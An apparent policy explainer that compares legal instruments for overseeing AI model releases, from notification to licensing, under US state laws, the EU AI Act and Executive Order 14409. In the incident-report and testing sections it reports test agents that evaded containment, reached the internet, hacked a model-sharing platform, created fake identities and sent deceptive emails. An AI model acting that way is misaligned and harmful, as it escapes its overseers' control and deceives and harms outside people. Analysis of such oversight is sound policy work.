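# From notification to licensing: legal instruments for government oversight of AI model releases

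## Six instruments and the questions that tell them apart

A government can oversee an AI model before its release in six ways. Notification requires the developer to report the model. In voluntary testing, the government tests the model by agreement with the developer, and in consultation it offers the developer advice. In a review, the government examines the model against a deadline. Preclearance forbids the release until an official agrees, and licensing requires the developer to hold a permission that officials can later take away. People use these names loosely in public debate, and in June 2026 this began to matter in the United States. On June 2 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department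 told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a license before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, as the law firm Mayer Brown reported in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Whether the letter contradicted the order depends on what "licensing" covers and on which law stood behind each document. Ordinary English settles neither point.

### Models, deployment and the risk at issue

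A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the most advanced models of its time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same definition. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a frontier model as a highly capable general model that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. It uses "could" because many of the practices it recommends apply before anyone knows what a model can do. It also acknowledges that this definition is too imprecise for a regulator to use.

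Executive Order 14409 has a narrower category, covered frontier models, which the director of the National Security Agency designates based on classified tests of cyber capability. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but showed only ordinary hacking ability would be a frontier model but might never be designated a covered one.

Deployment means putting a model to use, either inside the developer's own company (internal deployment) or by offering it to others (external deployment, or release). If rules apply only to release, a developer could use a model in its own research for months before any duty began. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approving frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs, and the first obstacle it lists is unsanctioned deployment, including internal use.

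Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage from misuse of a model or loss of control over it. Anderljung and colleagues' examples include a model that lets a non-expert make a new biological weapon and a model that evades human control through deception. They favor early intervention partly because models spread quickly. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, no later government order can recall every copy.

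### Where the government's power comes from

*An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) quotes the Supreme Court's statement that a federal agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers power on it. An official who wants to delay a model's release must therefore find authority in a statute, whether or not Congress wrote it with AI in mind.

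An executive order is a written directive from the president. It has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated, and a later president can generally revoke it (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). For example, an order issued on January 20, 2025, rescinded President Biden's October 2023 order on AI (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

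Agencies themselves act mainly through rules and orders. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, which the National Archives reproduces, has governed federal agencies since 1946 and defines both. A rule states law or policy for the future, usually for a whole class of people. An order disposes of a particular matter. In a letter to the Senate while the bill was pending, the Office of the Attorney General (1945) called this two-way division the basic scheme of the legislation. A regulation that made every developer above some size report its new models would be a rule; a decision that one company may not release one model would be an order. The Act places licensing decisions among the orders. (An executive order, despite its name, is not an order in this sense, because the Supreme Court does not count the president as an agency.)

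A court can then set aside an agency's action if it exceeds its statutory authority, skips a required procedure or is arbitrary, and can compel an action that the agency has unreasonably delayed. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, judges decide for themselves what a statute means and need not defer to the agency's reading.

To challenge an agency's action in court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that is traceable to the agency and that a court ruling would probably remedy. The action must also be final, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and that legal consequences follow. The Congressional Research Service notes that some courts have refused to review negotiating positions and press releases because these were not "agency action". So if an official phones a company and asks it to hold a model back for a few weeks,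 a judge may have nothing to review. Congress can also rule out review by statute, although courts presume that it has not.

### Eight questions

Any scheme for overseeing releases, under whatever name, gives an answer to each of these:

1. Must the developer do anything?
2. Must it wait before release?
3. What happens if the government does not answer?
4. Who bears the burden of proof?
5. By what standard does the government judge?
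6. Can the government refuse?
7. Can it withdraw permission later?
8. Who can go to court?

A duty to act is separate from a duty to wait. For example, a developer that must file a form on the day it releases a model does not have to delay the release.

A scheme's default rule determines what happens if the agency doesn't respond. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) describes "notice-of-intent" systems in environmental law, where a firm tells the agency what it plans and may go ahead unless the agency moves to stop it. Under a permit tailored to one applicant, the activity is unlawful until the agency approves it. An agency too busy or understaffed to respond therefore lets every activity proceed under a notice-of-intent system but blocks them all under tailored permits.

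Congress once considered a government-wide default. An early draft of the Administrative Procedure Act would have deemed a license application granted unless the agency decided it, or set it for a hearing, within 60 days. Congress dropped the idea and asked agencies only to proceed with "reasonable dispatch", according to the chapter *Section 9--Sanctions and Powers* in the Attorney General's 1947 manual on the Act. Each licensing statute therefore has to set its own deadline. If it doesn't, the applicant has to keep waiting or sue over the delay.

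The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. The general rule, according to the reference site USLegal, is that a license applicant must prove eligibility. Suppose that tests on a new model neither find a dangerous capability nor rule one out. This could happen often, since Anderljung and colleagues argue that such capabilities can arise unpredictably and escape detection. The developer then can't release the model if it has to prove safety, but can if the government has to prove danger.

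The standard determines how much proof is enough. Schuett and colleagues contrast a broad principle, for example that frontier systems should be "safe and secure", with a specific rule that prescribes a test protocol. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce than principles, but they adapt less well and go out of date. A broad standard also gives officials more room to refuse and gives courts less to judge a refusal against.

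A power to refuse lets officials block a model at the point of release. They can use what they learn afterward only if they can also withdraw permission or have some other power over a model already in use. Anderljung and colleagues expect the assessed risk of a deployed model to change as users discover capabilities and developers find ways to enhance it.

A developer whose model the government blocks can easily show the injury needed to sue. A citizen who fears the model has a much weaker claim, because a worry that everyone shares does not confer standing, and because courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law against someone else. Lawsuits will therefore probably push toward release more often than against it.

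### The instruments defined

Under *notification*, a developer must tell the government something but need not wait for an answer. In *voluntary testing*, the government examines a model with the developer's consent, and the developer may refuse or end the testing. *Consultation* is an exchange in which the government gives advice or a view before the developer decides.

In a *review*, the government examines a model before release, and the developer may proceed unless the government lawfully objects in time. *Preclearance* forbids the release of a particular model until the government approves it. A *license* is a continuing, conditional permission for a firm, activity or product, and the government can suspend or revoke it.

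| | Notification | Voluntary testing | Consultation | Review | Preclearance | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Must the developer act?** | Yes: report | No | Only if a law requires the exchange | Yes: submit the model | Yes: apply | Yes: apply, then keep to the conditions |
| **Must it wait?** | No | Only if it agreed to | At most until the exchange is over | Yes, for a set period | Yes, until approval | Yes, until the grant |
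| **If the government is silent** | Release may proceed | Release may proceed | Release may proceed | Release may proceed once the period ends | No release | No release without a license already in force |
| **Who bears the burden of proof?** | Nobody has to prove safety | Nobody, unless the agreement provides otherwise | Nobody | Usually the government, to justify an objection | Usually the developer | Usually the developer at the start; the agency needs grounds to revoke |
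| **By what standard?** | Complete and timely reporting | Whatever the parties agree | None that binds | Legal grounds for objecting | Legal test for approval | Legal test for the grant, then the conditions |
| **Can the government refuse?** | No | No | No | Yes, within the period | Yes | Yes |
| **Can it withdraw permission later?** | There is none to withdraw | There is none to withdraw | There is none to withdraw | Only under a further power | Only under a further power | Yes |
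| **Who can usually go to court?** | The developer, against the duty or a penalty | Seldom anyone | Seldom anyone, unless the law required the exchange | The developer, against an objection | The developer, against refusal or undue delay | The developer, against refusal, conditions or revocation |

Outsiders with a concrete injury of their own can sometimes sue as well, most plausibly over a formal approval or license.

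These are pure types, and real programs mix them. For example, the Army Corps of Engineers issues nationwide permits for filling wetlands, and some of these require the builder to give notice before work starts. The Administrative Conference of the United States (2015), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, observed in *Adoption of Recommendations* that the builder may have to include detailed plans for limiting the damage and wait for the Corps to authorize the work directly. When the builder must wait for approval, the notice requirement works as preclearance.

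### What the statute calls a license

American administrative law defines "license" much more broadly than everyday speech, in which a license is something like a pilot's, which a person earns, holds and can lose. Under section 551(8) of title 5 of the United States Code, in the National Archives text, the term includes any "agency permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, statutory exemption or other form of permission".

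Under that definition, an agency's one-time approval of a single model is a license, and so is a registration, at least if a firm needs it before it may act. The definition's closing words suggest that everything on the list is a form of permission, so a bare duty to report probably falls outside it. Writers on AI policy instead distinguish registration from licensing. Anderljung and colleagues group registration with reporting, as a way to let regulators see what developers are doing, and treat licensing as a separate way to make developers comply with safety standards.

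Drug law shows how much the two usages can differ. Under the rules in force in 1947, an application to sell a new drug took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the responsible federal official acted. Because the drug could be sold if the official did nothing, the scheme is a review in the table's terms. The Attorney General's manual, in *Section 9--Sanctions and Powers*, nonetheless describes the filing as an application for a license. A politician who promises no licensing and a lawyer who says the resulting scheme requires a license may therefore both be using the word correctly.

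The breadth was deliberate. The Office of the Attorney General told the Senate that the Act's definitions were very broad but would cause no trouble, because the operative sections were carefully limited. The definition helps determine which procedures apply once some other law requires permission, but it does not itself give any agency power. Under one such procedure, an agency must give a licensee written warning and a chance to comply before revoking a license, unless the licensee acted willfully or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise.

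Biber and Ruhl offer a sharper test for what they call a permit. A statute must grant the power to issue it, expressly or by implication. An administrative agency must exercise that power with some discretion and subject to judicial review. The result must be an affirmative grant of permission for something that the statute would otherwise prohibit. An instrument is a permit if and only if it meets all these conditions, whatever it is called. The Administrative Conference adopted much the same definition and applied it even to what an agency calls a "conditional exemption".

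Preclearance and licensing pass this test if a statute supports them. Notification, voluntary testing and consultation fail because none of them grants permission. Review is a borderline case. Biber and Ruhl count notice-of-intent systems as a light form of permit, but if release is lawful from the outset and the government only has a set period in which to object, there is no prohibition for a permit to lift.

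The test also has a gap because it presupposes authority from a statute. If officials induced developers to wait for approval without that authority, the arrangement would not count as a permit, even though the developers would still be waiting.

### Why the six do not form a ladder

Ranking the six instruments from mild to severe would combine several differences in a single scale: how much the government learns, which developers it reaches, whether it can stop a release and how long its hold lasts. Biber and Ruhl use a similar scale for permits alone, running from complete exemption to complete prohibition. That works tolerably well because everything on their scale is a form of permission, whereas the instruments here also include notification and voluntary testing.

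Voluntary testing can tell a government more about a model than compulsory notification, but only if the developer cooperates. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, to receive major new models before and after release, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Testers with that access can measure how well a model finds software flaws, while a compulsory notice might contain little beyond the model's name and release date. Yet the testers cannot stop a release whatever they find, and the developer can decline to take part next time. The same analysis warns of gaps in the coverage of the June 2026 order if major developers stay out. A duty to notify covers those developers too, so the government would at least learn that their models exist,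 provided someone enforces the duty.

Compulsory instruments are also hard to rank by strictness. An agency running preclearance under an undemanding standard might approve every model on the basis of a short form, while one conducting a review with full access to the model and clear grounds for objecting might block several. The Administrative Conference similarly notes that permits tailored to one applicant range from near-prohibitions to permits with few conditions. A license may be easy to obtain and still constrain a firm for years, because the agency can take it away.

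Choosing an instrument is therefore more about fit than severity. Biber and Ruhl recommend case-by-case permits where the possible harm is large and varies widely from case to case, and general permission where both the harm and the variation are small. Frontier models plausibly fall in the first category. But they also warn that the fixed costs of permitting weigh most on small firms and favor incumbents, and that individual decisions require far more work from the agency. *Certified Safe* answers part of this objection by noting that there are few frontier models, so a regulator would have few cases to decide. That would limit the regulator's workload, but it wouldn't reduce the fixed costs for a small firm trying to become a frontier developer.

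Governments can also combine instruments, which makes them even harder to rank. An agency that finds something alarming in a voluntary test cannot use the testing agreement to forbid the release. But if the agreement and the law let it share the finding, another agency that already has compulsory powers may be able to act on it.

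## Notification: a duty to inform the government

American states have mostly chosen notification to oversee frontier models. California turned to it after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill aimed at catastrophic harms, and convened a working group to propose a new framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). New York and Illinois then passed laws on the same template. President Biden imposed a federal reporting duty in October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The European Union has its own notification duty in force.

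People use "notification" for four different duties:

- **Notice that a model exists**, or soon will. Officials can receive it while training is still under way.
- **Notice before release**, which concerns a product about to reach customers.
- **Publication of a safety framework**, a document in which a company explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It describes the company's procedures, and one framework can cover many models.
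- **Incident reports**, which a developer sends after something has gone wrong.

None of these requires the developer to wait for an answer, but they differ widely in how much warning they give the government. In some cases the developer only posts a document on its own website, where officials and the public can read it.

### Notice that a model exists

Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the earliest notice. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, sufficiently powerful models. The reports had to cover the training, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The threshold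 was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The order drew its legal authority from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that, among other things, lets the president gather information from companies about the industrial base for national defense. Under section 705 of the Act, a person who willfully fails to report can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. It was debatable whether a law about defense production covered general-purpose commercial models, and no court settled the question before Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). The Commerce Department had still not finalized the rule for quarterly reports that it proposed in September 2024.

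The order is no longer in force, but state laws still use its threshold. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law-firm briefing, notes that the laws in Illinois, California and New York all use the same figure.

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act has a similar trigger at a lower level. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly the potential for large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or of learning that the model will meet it. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the duty can arise before training ends. In the notice, the provider may argue that its model poses no such risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the release can still go ahead, but the provider must evaluate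 the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when its provider has not given notice.

New York and Illinois require much less information. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has nearly the same provision. A large frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the 10²⁶ threshold and whose group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. Neither statute requires it to list the company's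 models.

The states learn more about unreleased models through another duty. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. New York and Illinois impose the same duty, but the agency must agree to any other schedule. These summaries could matter a lot because, as Narayan (2026) observes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, laboratories often run more advanced models internally than they offer to the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

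### Notice at release and published frameworks

California requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the release date, intended uses, restrictions and a few similar facts. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. New York and Illinois copied these provisions almost word for word.

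Because the law lets developers publish the report "concurrently" with the model, a developer can comply by posting both in the same minute, which leaves officials no time to react before release. The duty is also light for companies that already publish a system card, the technical document that often accompanies a new model, because a system card that contains the required information counts as the report.

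Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. It must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the precautions that apply above them, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and can change them, as long as it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

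The framework has legal force because a large developer can be fined for breaking it. A company that promises in its framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, and then skips the test, has violated SB 53 even if the model turns out to be harmless. This also gives lawyers a reason to draft cautiously, since every added commitment is another one the company could be fined for breaking.

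All three states define a frontier model by computing power alone. A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations therefore stays in the category long after better models overtake it, and a more capable model can fall outside the law if it is trained more efficiently. The California Legislature anticipated part of this problem and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027, but these recommendations do not change the law by themselves.

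### Incident reports

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident". New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and that period can start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In all three states, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

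The definition of an incident is narrow, because three of its four categories require actual harm: theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, these provisions would not require the developer to report the theft, even though a warning would be most useful at that point.

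The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. An episode from July 2026 shows how hard this category could be to apply. Narayan describes how OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, with some safeguards off. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, reached the internet together and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Nobody died, and the duty to report would depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI, what the test was designed to elicit and how much the risk had grown. A developer could argue each point in its own favor. A federal discussion draft would drop the requirement of actual harm but would also leave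 out deception, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The laws offer some protection against developers that stay silent. Members of the public can also report incidents, and California and Illinois bar developers from retaliating against safety staff who alert the authorities to a catastrophic danger or a violation. However, only large frontier developers face civil penalties for failing to report incidents, even though all three laws require smaller ones to report them too.

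### Which duties are in force

| Law | What the developer must tell | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Training, security of weights and red-team results | Ongoing | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Revoked January 20, 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | That a model meets the condition for systemic risk | Two weeks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty in force since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
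| California SB 53 | Framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, incidents | By release for transparency reports; 15 days for incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, plus a disclosure statement | By release for transparency reports; 72 hours for incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing statement | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
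| Illinois SB 315 | The same as New York, plus audit reports | By release for transparency reports; 72 hours for incidents | The same as New York | Starts January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

In December 2026, only the European and Californian duties bind developers. Alston & Bird, a law firm, confirms the Californian start date. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state opened its registration portal in November, as Chip Dispatch reported in *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). In July, Illinois became the third state with such a law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the mandatory independent audit as one of the law's main additions to the shared template.

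Congress could displace the state laws but has not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes.

For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum European penalty is $300 million, while the maximum for a first violation in New York is $1 million. A company that never filed its New York disclosure statement would owe $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs. The $365,000 is less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to have the duty. Fines this small probably deter companies more through publicity than through the money they lose.

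### What a government gains from notice

Notification gives officials information they might not otherwise have. Major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but the California Legislature found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A legal duty also applies to companies that would prefer not to disclose anything.

An agency that learns of a training run months before release also has time to hire specialists or ask the developer for a voluntary test. Executive Order 14110 and Article 52 can provide that much warning, but the state transparency reports cannot. The quarterly summaries of internal use may partly fill this gap.

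A third benefit of notification is that it creates a record for later enforcement. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must keep the redacted information for five years. After an accident, an attorney general could compare what the developer published with what it knew.

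But notice does not establish that a model is safe. Nobody in the California government has to judge a model's safety before its release. Illinois's auditors will come closest to doing so, but they will examine whether a developer has complied with the law, including by following its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

Notice also does not give anyone the power to stop a release. Suppose a large developer truthfully reports that its new model can help a novice build a biological weapon, and releases it anyway. If the company's framework prohibited the release, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the framework allowed it, the company has complied with SB 53, and the state would need to use another law. The California Legislature acknowledged this limit, declaring that its purpose was transparency and that safety "will depend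 in part on frontier developers taking due care".

### When filing means approval

China's system shows how a duty to file can grow into more than notification. A company that offers generative AI to the public there must complete a procedure called *bei'an*, usually translated as "filing" or "registration". Chinese law has a separate word, *xuke*, for a license. The procedure comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. Under those rules, a provider files within ten working days *after* starting its service, and the authorities have thirty working days to issue a filing number or explain what is missing. As written, those rules require only notification. In August 2023 the government extended the procedure to generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion and also required them to undergo a security assessment.

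In practice, companies have to wait for approval. Baidu, for example, opened its chatbot Ernie to the general public in August 2023 only after regulators had approved it. According to Loesel, regulators began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its conformity to "core socialist values", which turned registration into licensing. Loesel is arguing against prerelease vetting in the United States and so has a motive to emphasize this change. Regardless of that motive, a filing is preclearance if a service cannot launch until officials accept it and they can refuse. If they can also withdraw their acceptance later, the filing works much like a license.

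A large developer may not operate in New York without filing a disclosure statement, but the RAISE Act gives officials no power to reject a statement because they consider a model dangerous. The required contents are mostly business details, though the responsible office can prescribe the form and ask for further information. If the office began treating statements as incomplete until it approved of a developer's safety plan, New York would in practice be running a preclearance system. A developer could challenge that in court, and the challenge would be easier if the statute said that a filing takes effect on receipt. Some US export rules on encryption let a company proceed once it has notified the government, which shows that a legislature or agency can clearly distinguish notification from approval.

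### Whether agencies can use what they receive

The main objection to notification is that agencies will collect reports they cannot use. New York's law, for example, assigns the work to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office got its first full-time hire only in September 2026, just over three months before the law was to take effect (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In California, the reports go to an emergency-management agency. To judge a developer's tests for biological or hacking risks, an agency needs people who could have designed such tests, and AI companies are trying to hire the same people.

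Reports are even less useful when they are scattered across three states, because a pattern of minor incidents might be visible only to someone who could see all the filings. Narayan proposes that states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York's law would help, since it lets the office pass incident reports and internal-risk summaries to other government bodies at its discretion. But the Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors, and a shared state database would have the same weakness.

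Defenders of notification reply that it places little burden on developers, particularly where an existing system card satisfies the duty, and that stronger instruments depend on it. An agency cannot review models it does not know about, or set sensible licensing standards without knowing what developers already test for. The states have also begun to address the shortage of staff. In New York, large developers will pay the office's running costs in proportionate shares, and on November 17 Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

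An incident report that nobody reads for six months is useless as a warning, but it is still good evidence in a lawsuit two years later. A developer that knows this has a reason to file accurately. Notification therefore retains some value even when the agency is weak, whereas a weak agency running a preclearance system would either delay every release or approve models without understanding them.

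The claim that notice prepares the way for stronger instruments is more speculative, and opponents such as Loesel find that prospect alarming. Signs of it have already appeared in New York, where Spangler reported that Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". How well notice prepares officials for such decisions will depend on what developers have to submit. An agency might learn a good deal about dangerous capabilities from several years of test results and internal-risk summaries, but it would learn nothing about them from a list of a company's owners.

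## Voluntary testing and consultation

Officials have to run a model to find out what it can do, but none of the state notification laws requires developers to give them access. Governments have instead obtained access by agreement. American and British officials have tested frontier models this way before release since 2024, and Executive Order 14409 relies on the same method. Officials also advise companies, and a developer eager to launch can mistake that advice for permission, although it seldom has that legal effect.

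### Testing by consent

In voluntary testing, an agreement sets which models the testers see, at what stage and on what terms. In 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described as the first of their kind between the government and the industry. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson confirmed that the two older partnerships continued under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

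Under these agreements, CAISI may evaluate models before and after release, and developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A model with its safeguards on may refuse to help write an attack program that it is able to write, so testers who see only the refusal learn how well the safeguards work, but not what someone who stole the weights could do with them. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

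The UK AI Security Institute works on a similar basis. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, an agreement between the company and Britain's technology department (DSIT), provides for the institute to get "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. It runs for 36 months and is expressly voluntary and not legally binding, so the institute could not go to court if Google withheld a model. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary too. The institute's specialists look for weaknesses in the companies' safeguards and help to strengthen them.

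In one published evaluation, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024. The tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and compared o1 with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one American test of 40 publicly available security puzzles, o1 solved 45%, including three cryptography problems that none of the comparison models had solved. The best comparison model solved 35%. The institutes called the findings preliminary because they had worked with limited time and resources.

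Newer models score much higher, but the design is still instructive. The testers compared o1 with models already on the market, so they could estimate how much extra hacking ability its release would make available. They set no pass mark, and nobody had to decide whether the increase was acceptable. They published their findings about two weeks after the release, so only OpenAI and the two governments could have used them beforehand.

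### Who holds the results, and what follows from refusal

The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier American agreements made no provision for public transparency about testing. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of the recipients, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who gave that instruction.

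Governments have good reasons to keep some test results private. For example, a detailed account of how testers broke a model's safeguards would help other people break them. But if the government publishes nothing, a developer can advertise that officials tested its model, and customers cannot learn whether the tests went well.

A developer that refuses testing breaks no law, but it loses the chance to learn of flaws that government testers can find and its own staff missed. NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their security after CAISI and the UK institute identified problems in their systems. A company may also worry that officials will respond to a refusal by using some other power. The testing agreement would not have to authorize such a response, so it is hard to show whether the worry is justified.

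For catastrophic risk, the main weakness of voluntary testing is that developers can refuse it. A developer that has cut corners has more reason to refuse than one that already takes dangerous capabilities seriously. In August 2026, Britain's AI minister defended the voluntary system but did not rule out making pre-deployment testing a legal requirement, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

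The debate followed an episode that showed testing can itself be dangerous. Over four days in July, the UK institute ran 122 cyber tests on agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The agents created fake GitHub identities and sent deceptive emails to real software maintainers. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off key safeguards. It found no resulting real-world harm and has since begun building new network controls. A law requiring testing would lead to more such experiments, so it would also need to set containment rules for testers.

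### Section 3(b) step by step

Executive Order 14409 directed several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Section 3(b), as printed in the Federal Register, lists three things that developers "would be able to" do under the framework.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials. Because the test is classified and agencies share assessments only "as appropriate", the developer might learn the decision but not how close the model came to the threshold. The order sets no deadline for an answer. It also does not require a request before a model can be designated, though the NSA could hardly test an unreleased model without access to it.

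Under the order, the developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The 30 days are counted back from that release, which comes before the public release, although news reports often count from the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on March 31, government testers could have it from March 1, and the public might get it in May.

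The 30-day period is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Section 3(b) gives testers no power to extend the period or object to the release, even if they find something alarming near the end. The arrangement is therefore voluntary testing rather than review, and section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

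The developer and the government then jointly select trusted partners to receive early access to the model for defensive purposes. For example, a power grid operator could use the model to find and repair flaws in its own software before criminals have the same model. But the order sets no selection criteria, no procedure for resolving disagreements, and no period of exclusive access. A long head start would help defenders, but it would also give the chosen companies a commercial advantage.

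The White House presented the program as limited. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* quoted its statement that laboratories would share models voluntarily and that the government was not overseeing all new models. In the same report, Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the order is vague about how models are chosen.

### The unpublished framework

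On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the framework had been complete by the deadline, but would not describe its contents or say which companies had seen it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official implied that the document was unclassified but said this was no reason to "broadcast" it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 White House staff went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan.

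Most of what outsiders know about the text comes from unnamed people whom the administration briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported these provisions:

- A covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.
- Open models, whose weights anyone can download, fall outside it.
- During the 30-day period the model stays in a high-security environment, detailed logs record who uses it, and employees have limited access.
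- Officials from several agencies take part in the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. This makes the tests more realistic, because late changes to a model can alter what it does. But a developer that has already set a launch date will find it expensive to act on any problems the tests reveal.

The restriction on employees could matter more than the testing. If it applies to the developer's own staff, as Nolan suggests, it would limit internal deployment, which most proposals for release oversight do not cover. But the limit would last only 30 days and come near the end of development, when staff might already have been using the model for months.

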